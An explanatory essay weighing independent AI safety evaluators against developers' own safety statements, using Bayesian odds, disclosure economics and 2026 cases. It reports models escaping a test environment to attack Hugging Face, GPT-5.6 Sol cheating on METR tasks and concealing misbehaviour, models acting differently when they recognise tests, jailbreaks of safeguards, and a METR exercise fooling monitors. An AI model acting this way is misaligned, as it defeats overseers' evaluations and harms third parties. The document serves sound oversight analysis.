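# Are independent AI safety watchdogs more trustworthy than AI developers' own safety statements?

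## Who makes statements about AI safety, and what kinds of statement they make

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Two groups make most public statements about AI safety. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They test their own models and publish their conclusions. A company's statement about its own models or practices is a self-report. Watchdogs are bodies outside the developers that publish judgements about AI safety. Some test models before public release, while others work only from what the companies have published.

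AI developers have supplied most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Outside checking is growing, but mostly at developers' invitation. When President Trump met AI executives in September 2026, six companies signed a document promising, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the promise is voluntary.

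### What developers publish

A safety framework is a set of rules a developer writes for itself, in which it names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and describes the protections it intends to have in place when a model reaches that threshold. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold is the ability to replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

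AI developers can change the safety rules they write for themselves. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes entries for updated thresholds on automated AI research and novel weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interpreted the third version of Anthropic's framework as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking, responses to harmful requests, honesty and ordinary skills such as coding. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside testers for some. Developers can also amend a card after release. OpenAI (2026) amended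 its GPT-6 Astra card on September 22, to add results from updated versions of some of its behaviour tests, and again on September 29.

A risk report, published every few months, gives a company's assessment of the total danger posed by all its models, including unreleased ones, and its reasons for that assessment. The August report describes Anthropic's position as of July 15, 2026. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing ends that their developers did not intend) presents an argument in eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic then lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes. A reader who doubts one of the claims can at least see how it fits into the argument.

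Outside these documents, developers make looser statements in launch posts, on product pages and through staff on social media. On the product page for its newer model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic describes the safeguards as "robust" and refers readers to the system card for the results. That description is also a self-report, but any evidence for it is in the system card.

### Who watches from outside

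Evaluators are the watchdogs that test models or examine a developer's evidence themselves. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer without human help. It has lately also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. According to a profile in Business Standard, Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. The profile also cites an earlier Business Insider report that METR had around 35 employees. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people in charge of it. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. Commercial firms also do evaluations. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy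 Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees.

"An outside evaluator assessed the model" can describe different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three. Outside teams may run their own tests on an early version of a model. Specialists, such as biologists, may try tasks from their field and rate how much the model helped. Or outsiders may review the company's methods and results without repeating the experiments. OpenAI chose this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, when it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure the experiments needed, so the assessors examined OpenAI's procedure and recommended changes, some of which the company adopted.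 METR both runs its own tests and reviews developers' work. In May 2026, it published a review of the written argument in one section of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026).

Government institutes do similar testing, and the two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their findings may eventually have more influence than a nonprofit's, because a government can delay a release. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* summarised press reports that the White House was working on a more systematic way to approve models, and that CAISI and the National Security Agency were expected to play a central part in setting and monitoring the standards.

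Other watchdogs do not need access to unreleased models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives developers letter grades in its AI Safety Index, based largely on published material. The Midas Project also uses public information. In July 2026, it argued that SpaceXAI may have broken a California law by releasing its model Grok 4.5 without the required transparency reports, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Anyone with a web browser can look for a missing document, which strengthens this kind of finding.

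A few organizations write standards for audits and evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how outsiders should audit developers. An audit here means a check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that isn't public. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions for evaluators about those conditions and their conflicts of interest. Readers can use such standards to judge an evaluator's work, though the organizations that write them may not say whether a particular model is dangerous.

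Campaign groups want governments or companies to act. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation called the attack a "warning shot" and urged the US government to respond. The group was interpreting facts that came from Hugging Face, which detected the attack, and from OpenAI, which admitted that its models were behind it.

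The same organization can make different kinds of statement. The Center for AI Safety writes newsletters that warn of more escapes unless AI development deliberately slows down, and it has also built a test of how readily models engage in political manipulation. The type of organization is therefore a poor guide to the type of statement, so readers have to judge the statement itself.

### Five things a safety claim can be about

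When people call a model "safe" or "dangerous", they mean one of several narrower claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

Capability claims describe what a model can do. OpenAI writes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra "is a significant step up in cyber capabilities and meets our Critical ...". OpenAI means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testers usually support such claims by scoring the model on set tasks. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

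A score alone does not establish whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic also asked specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model would help someone plan a chemical or biological attack. Two of the chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. The company writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses the lower weapons threshold, so it treats the model as if it does.

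Behaviour claims describe how a model tends to act. They need separate evidence from claims about what it can do, because a model that can do harm may seldom do any. The Center for AI Safety reported that METR said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than any other public model METR has assessed. Developers also publish behaviour findings. OpenAI reported in an overview that when it simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, its monitors flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts depend on what the monitors catch, and OpenAI concedes in the same overview that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models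 believe nobody is watching.

Safeguard claims are about the filters, refusals and access controls that should stop users from reaching a model's dangerous abilities. Before the release of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute took only hours to find universal jailbreaks for the model's hacking abilities. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a safeguard across a wide range of requests. OpenAI says it dealt with the jailbreaks before releasing the model to the public.

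A safeguard can also fail because nobody switched it on. In the August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its bioweapon filters had not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. An outsider attacking the public product could have measured how well the filters resisted attacks, but probably wouldn't have discovered this gap.

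Overall-risk claims combine the other findings into an assessment of how worried to be. In its September system card, Anthropic wrote of misalignment that "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". Anthropic infers this rating from the chain of claims in its risk report, not directly from a test result. It changed the rating from "very low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain. The rating is therefore a judgement, and two careful people with the same evidence could word it differently.

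Rule-keeping claims are about whether a company did what its own framework requires. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. The podcast host Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Reaching the threshold breaks no promise, but a company that fails to notice or admit that it has done so may also delay these precautions. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the threshold. METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November.

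METR doubted Anthropic's claim about following the rules, but in the same sentence it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A headline that reported only one of these judgments would have misled people about the other.

### Being in a position to know, and having reason to say

To be trustworthy, any of these sources needs to be able to tell whether its statements are true, which takes access to the evidence and the time and skill to interpret it. It also needs a reason to say what it knows, which depends on what it would gain or lose by distorting the truth and on whether anyone else can stop it from publishing.

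Knowledge of an AI system and freedom to speak candidly about it don't always go together. A developer has the training records, the test scores of unreleased models and the staff who built them, but it also sells the product. A campaign group that takes nothing from developers can speak as bluntly as it likes, but on most questions it knows only what others have disclosed.

Evaluators fall between these, though their positions vary. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR had nearly the opposite problem in the autumn of 2026, when it could not publish everything it had learned. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic then redacted the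 most important evidence from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Developers usually know more about their systems, but watchdogs usually have less to gain from a reassuring answer. Which is more trustworthy therefore depends on whether, for a given kind of claim, the watchdog's independence makes up for its more limited information. It also depends on how independent the particular watchdog is and how candid the particular developer is.

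## Working out how much one statement should change your mind

A company's statement that its model is low-risk is evidence only to the extent that the company would have said something different about a dangerous model. If it would have published the same statement either way, readers learn nothing from it, even if it is true. A tester who can't tell dangerous models from harmless ones will write similar reports about both, and so will a company that can tell but doesn't want to disclose what it found.

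Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this idea into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 20% chance of danger means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds of danger after the statement = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the source would make this statement if the model were dangerous, divided by the chance that it would make it if the model were not. A ratio above 1 should make the reader more worried, and a ratio below 1 less worried. A ratio of exactly 1 should leave the reader's beliefs unchanged. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such news neutral. To convert odds back into a probability, the reader can divide the odds by one plus the odds.

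### A worked example

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer will either say "low risk" or give a warning. It says "low risk" for 99% of low-risk models and 80% of dangerous ones, because it sometimes misses the danger and sometimes plays it down. An evaluator with limited access says "low risk" for 90% of low-risk models and 40% of dangerous ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for a real developer or evaluator.

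| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the model is dangerous | Chance of hearing it if the model is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer says "low risk" | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 17% |
| Evaluator says "low risk" | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 10% |
| Both say so, independently | 32% | 89% | 0.36 | 8% |
| Developer warns | 20% | 1% | 20 | 83% |
| Evaluator warns | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |

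In the first row, 0.25 times 0.81 gives odds of about 0.20, and dividing 0.20 by 1.20 gives a probability of 17%. Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and developers call 160 of those low-risk. They also call 792 of the 800 harmless models low-risk. So 160 of the 952 models they call low-risk are dangerous, or 17%.

The developer's reassurance should barely change your mind about whether a model is dangerous, but its warning should change it a great deal. How far to trust a source therefore depends partly on whether it is reassuring you or warning you. In this example a developer's warning is also stronger evidence than a watchdog's, because the developer almost never raises a false alarm. This doesn't mean the developer is more honest, since it keeps quiet about four out of five dangerous models.

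Developers' admissions can't replace outside testing, though, because developers would warn about only 40 of the 200 dangerous models. The evaluator would flag 120 of them, but would also raise 80 false alarms.

If the two sources disagree, the reader can multiply both ratios in the same way. The chance of danger is 69% if the developer warns and the evaluator reassures, and 55% if the developer reassures and the evaluator warns.

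These results depend on a few numbers that are hard to know. The developer's warning is such strong evidence because its false-alarm rate is only 1%. At 5%, the warning would raise the chance of danger to only 50%, less than the evaluator's warning would. The evaluator's advantage in reassuring people could also disappear. Suppose it has only a few days to test the public version of the model, and so says "low risk" about 95% of harmless models and 77% of dangerous ones. Its reassurance then leaves the chance of danger at 17%, the same as the developer's, even if the evaluator has no reason to mislead anyone.

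### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that harms the speaker, such as a developer reporting its own failure. Such statements deserve extra weight because people and companies seldom say false things that damage themselves. In Bayes' rule, this low chance of a false admission makes the likelihood ratio high.

A developer's warning about its own model deserves extra weight only if giving it really hurts the developer. A warning that a model is dangerously powerful may also attract customers and investors. If the developer in the example gave such warnings about 10% of its harmless models, a warning would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 33%. People disagreed about this kind of warning in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi took the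 company's word for it, while acknowledging that some people were asking whether Anthropic was lying. Anthropic had shown real bugs in public and the biggest technology and security firms were cooperating, so Zvi thought a false claim would "quickly and obviously backfire". That argument relies on outsiders being able to catch the lie, so it would be much weaker for a warning that nobody could check.

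An admission can also be stronger evidence for one claim than for another. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. The disclosure is very good evidence that the break-in happened. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI volunteers bad news, because Hugging Face had detected the attack and could have told the public itself.

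The same principle applies to watchdogs. Imagine a campaign group that warns about 95% of dangerous models and 85% of harmless ones. Its warning would raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only about 22%. If the group instead said that the model was not a serious worry, the chance would fall to about 8%, lower than after the evaluator's reassurance. Readers who discount companies' reassurances because they are predictable should discount campaigners' warnings for the same reason, and pay close attention when either says the opposite of what it usually says.

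### When two sources rely on the same evidence

The 8% in the table assumes that the two reassurances are independent. That word has a narrower meaning in probability than in discussions of watchdogs. Two statements are independent if, once you know whether the model is dangerous, hearing one doesn't help you predict the other. You can multiply the two ratios without adjustment only if this is true.

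Suppose instead that the evaluator sees only test results that the developer chose. A developer that calls a dangerous model low-risk will probably hand over results that make it look low-risk. Say the evaluator then agrees 80% of the time if the model is dangerous, instead of 40%, and still 90% of the time if it is not. The ratio of these two rates rises from 0.44 to 0.89, and the chance of danger after both statements is 15%, not 8%. If the evaluator repeated whatever the developer said, its statement would add no evidence, and the chance would stay at 17%.

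Reviews of a developer's own evidence can still be useful. A reviewer can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results, or that a test was too easy, and reviewers do sometimes disagree with the company, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's research threshold show. But they can't easily notice a result that the company left out. Their judgement of the argument may be independent even though the developer supplies the facts.

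A developer can produce a similar effect by choosing among evaluators. Suppose it hires three like the one in the example, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publicises a favourable report whenever it gets one. It will have a favourable report for 78% of dangerous models and almost every harmless one. A reader who sees one such report and doesn't know about the other two evaluators would put the chance of danger at 10%, when it should be 16%. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how sellers reveal quality, describes the same problem with credit ratings. When issuers shop around and disclose selectively, the published ratings can be biased even if every agency's estimate is unbiased.

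AI developers have left themselves room to choose what gets reported. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks and gave every one a zero on committing to let outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression. A company might still behave well without such a promise, but expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained that the external reviewers involved in companies' disclosures were not truly independent.

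Sources can also make the same mistake without sharing any funding or data. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can behave well only when they recognise a test. The developer and an honest, well-funded evaluator may then both see good behaviour and wrongly expect it to continue in real use. A second evaluator using similar tests would add little compared with a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaved in real work.

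### Cheap talk

So far, the chances of a speaker making each statement have been assumptions. Economists have tried to work out what a self-interested speaker would choose to say, starting with "cheap talk", meaning statements that are free to make and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. In the model, the sender divides the possible facts into bands and in effect reveals only which band the truth is in. In general, the closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the messages can be.

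An example shows where the bands come from. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the developer knows the figure, and the public sets its level of caution to match its own best estimate. The developer wants the public to be cautious, but 10 points less than the risk warrants. It can't credibly announce the exact figure, because people know that if the risk were 60, it would want them to believe 50.

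The developer can credibly say "low" when the risk is below 70 and "high" when it is above 70. If the public hears "low", it assumes the risk is in the middle of that band and sets its caution at 35. If it hears "high", it sets its caution at 85. When the true risk is exactly 70, the developer wants caution of 60, halfway between 35 and 85, so it has no preference between the two words. It prefers to say "low" below 70 and "high" above 70, so it is willing to tell the truth in both cases. But "low" could mean any risk from 0 to 70.

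If the developer wanted only 2 points less caution than the facts warranted, it could credibly use as many as five bands. If it wanted at least 25 points less, no message would carry any information. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* explains that a sender and receiver who want the same thing can communicate everything, but if their interests are completely opposed, they can do no better than if the sender's messages were unrelated to the facts.

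This suggests reading words such as "low" and "robust" as covering a wide range of possibilities when a company with a product to sell uses them. A change of wording can still be informative, especially when it goes against the company's interest, as when Anthropic changed its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

But many safety claims are not pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure at the other. In verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A score on a test that outsiders can repeat is close to the verifiable end, while a judgement about overall risk is much closer to cheap talk. Legal penalties and the risk of a damaged reputation can discourage some lies even when claims are difficult to check.

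### What silence means

In theory, even a seller's own statements can be very informative if they can be verified. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in a box and can't lie about it, but may say nothing. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, so the seller does best by disclosing the true number.

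When many sellers can disclose the quality of their products, the one with the best product does so to stand out. The second best would then look worse than it is if it stayed silent, so it discloses too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for AI, nobody would need to force companies to publish safety results, and readers could treat every missing result as the worst possible one.

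Milgrom reached the same conclusion about full disclosure, but also considered a case closer to a real system card, in which the seller has many facts about its product and the buyer has time for only a few. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A reader of a document with ten good test results might ask how many tests the company ran.

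The evidence suggests that unraveling has not happened in AI. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results tied to a specific model for only 31 of them, nine of which had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The article has no comparable figures for American companies, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies, from several countries, tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

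Unraveling depends on assumptions that Dranove and Jin list, and several fail here. One is that sellers know their own quality. SemiAnalysis could not tell whether the silent companies had tested in private or had not tested, so a company with a bad result can stay silent and look the same as one with no result. Even a company that has tested may not know how safe its model is if the model behaves differently under test.

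The argument also depends on readers being able to tell when something is missing. In Milgrom's main model the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Hardly anyone can verify that about an AI developer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting tests of AI systems, would have testers disclose whether they had run unreported evaluations on earlier versions, and how they deal with the "file drawer" of unreported results. Until companies do this routinely, readers will often not know that something has been left out. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed six cases of worrying model behaviour from the previous six months and conceded that its earlier disclosures had been sporadic and too infrequent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*, a Russian-language news story. Anyone who had assumed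 that no announcement meant no incidents would have been wrong.

Disclosure isn't free, so it would be a mistake to assume the worst about every company that stays silent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* points out that good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas reporting risks could expose the company to lawsuits. Dranove and Jin explain that when disclosure has a cost, only sellers above some level of quality find it worthwhile. Those who stay silent therefore include sellers of mediocre products as well as terrible ones.

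Buyers also have to punish silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others weren't suspicious enough of what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety documents rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a company left out. Even AI buyers who notice an omission may not care enough, because a customer who wants cheap code has little reason to pay extra for the safety of bystanders, such as Hugging Face in the July attack.

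Companies may also stay silent about a risk because disclosing it could reduce demand for the whole industry. Dranove and Jin note that cigarette makers have all been reluctant to disclose long-term harm for this reason, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others. Similarly, if an AI company advertised its model as less likely than a rival's to help with a bioweapon, it would remind customers that both models might help with one.

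Forcing companies to publish everything they find would solve only part of the problem, because it could give them a reason to look less hard. A drug company, for example, may limit its studies of side effects to avoid disclosing the results. A publishing requirement works better when companies are also required to test.

An evaluator's silence is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the developer in the worked example blocks half of the evaluator's warnings but none of its reassurances. If a reader knows that the evaluator tested the model and then hears nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 20% to 60%, the same as after a published warning. But if evaluators test only half of all models, and nobody announces which, silence raises it to just 24%. Requiring developers to announce every outside test in advance would therefore help, but it isn't enough if the findings always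 stay private, because then good and bad results both lead to silence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes disclosing that a review took place without disclosing its findings, because outsiders then have no basis for judging whether the developer dealt with any problems.

Silence is most informative when the speaker probably has the result and normally publishes it. Suppose one developer publishes weapons tests for 95% of its harmless models and 50% of its dangerous ones. If it releases a model without them, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 20% to 71%. Another developer publishes tests for only 4% of its harmless models and 1% of its dangerous ones, so the same omission raises the chance from 20% to just under 21%. The omission counts more against the more open company because it departs from that company's usual practice, though this may seem unfair.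 The secretive company's silence leaves readers about as worried as before, with almost no evidence to reassure them.

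## Checking what the source was able to see

The evaluator in the worked example missed more of the dangerous models when it had only a few days with the public version. Real evaluators' mistakes also depend on how much access developers give them. A developer can examine anything it owns, so it has a large advantage on this check.

### What only the developer has

The best reason to believe developers is that they hold nearly all the evidence. They have the training data, records of how staff and customers use a model, reports of what has gone wrong, and versions of the model without safeguards. They can also read the model's raw reasoning, the intermediate text it produces while working on a problem, which companies often hide from users. If a test gives a strange result, they can ask the people who trained the model about it.

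Developers also have models that outsiders have never used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in autumn 2026 involved three unreleased models, which the company had finished training between July and October. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate, but the argument fails once the internal models are included.

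Unreleased models matter for safety because they can already do harm. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 METR essay, compares testing before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main danger is to the customer. AI agents can also harm people who aren't customers, as OpenAI's did in July when they attacked Hugging Face from a test environment.

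Outsiders usually see much less than this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by AVERI, that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Companies also often updated their systems without letting outside testers look again. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged this handicap in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of AI progress because most research happens inside the companies, and that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture.

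But a company can have the evidence and not look at it. OpenAI had records of everything its agents did in July, yet it didn't know they were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). At least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounts. By then Hugging Face, which could examine only its own systems, had contacted the FBI. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for almost a year on its feedback platforms, although the company had everything it needed to notice. A developer has an information advantage only if it monitors its models well, and readers can't assume that every developer does.

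### Reading what companies publish

Outsiders with no special access can use published documents to settle some claims about whether a company kept its promises, because the old version of a dropped promise usually remains available. In the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Anyone can check that finding by comparing the companies' old and new documents.

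The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers and whether it lets outsiders test models before release. For the July edition, they covered nine companies using evidence available by June 3. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, such as risk assessment and governance. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each of the six areas, then averaged those results to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic scored highest with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

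The institute acknowledges that its graders can't verify what companies say and have to assume that official reports are true. It also says they couldn't assess how well companies protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose this, and that they have trouble telling whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a grade partly measures openness. For the first time, xAI failed to answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Readers can't easily tell how much of that fall is due to secrecy.

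Graders have no good way to score a company that discloses little. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that if graders mark a company down for what it doesn't disclose, the grade stops being an honest estimate of how safe the company is. But if they make their best guess instead, he says, a company with something bad to hide gains by hiding it. A website called AI Lab Watch once gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind employees said they trusted the site less as a result.

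A C+ in the index is therefore good evidence about what a company has published and promised, but fairly weak evidence about whether its latest model is dangerous. The grade can also go out of date quickly. For example, the institute's staff stopped collecting evidence about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Testing the model

An evaluator can settle some capability claims using only the public product. If the model writes a working exploit for a tester, it has that ability, whatever the company believes. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations, three of which, all of Chinese models, involved no help from the developer. Public access is also enough to prove that a safeguard has failed. It's much harder to prove that a safeguard works or that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, but a filter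 may have stopped it, or a better prompt might have worked.

Testing before release helps mainly because the developer still has time to act. For example, Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. But the tested version may differ from the one customers get. A company can change the filters, give the model a new tool or rewrite its standing instructions, and any of these changes may affect what users can do with it.

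Testing a version without safeguards lets evaluators separate what the model can do from what the filters stop. If they try hard and the unprotected model still can't help with a weapon, the protected one probably can't either, which makes a claim that the model lacks that capability much more convincing. Seeing the model's raw reasoning helps evaluators check claims about its behaviour, because they can sometimes read that it has recognised a test or is planning to cheat, but they still learn only how it behaves under test.

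### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the evaluator METR had nearly all of this access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and still couldn't measure the model's abilities (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk, and told it about incidents inside the company.

METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

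| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. The range is so wide because excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

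METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. To reach this conclusion, it had to rely on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it isn't fully independent evidence, on the question where an independent measurement would have been most useful.

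This problem came from METR's tasks, so more access wouldn't have solved it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, so estimates in that range are unstable. METR also suspects that the wording of its prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes weaknesses in other kinds of test in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Hacking exercises may reward skill at puzzles. Small changes to a prompt can change the score, and a test can be too easy to give warning or too hard to detect a real danger. Developers face the same difficulties when they test their own models, despite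 their better access, so readers should be wary of a precise capability score from either kind of source.

METR was more confident about Sol's behaviour because OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this mildly reassuring, since a company that can catch this much would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power. By the same reasoning, METR would worry more if future models appeared much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour, so a normal test before release can't settle the question. OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later, which suggests it is less able to catch misbehaviour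 than METR had thought.

### Looking inside the company

Internal documents let an evaluator check the reasoning behind an overall-risk claim. In March 2026, for example, METR reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work, using an unredacted copy and other materials from Anthropic (METR, 2026). No document can completely settle such a claim, because it is partly a forecast, but a reviewer who has seen the evidence can judge whether the forecast follows from it.

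Evaluators can check more if they work with a company's internal models and staff. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study in early 2026, as well as private information about how the companies used them. The report also describes an exercise in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI and tried to get past the systems meant to catch one. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, so METR judged that a current model, whose reasoning can be monitored, would find this very hard. Evaluators need inside access to settle claims about safeguards like these because the public can't test them.

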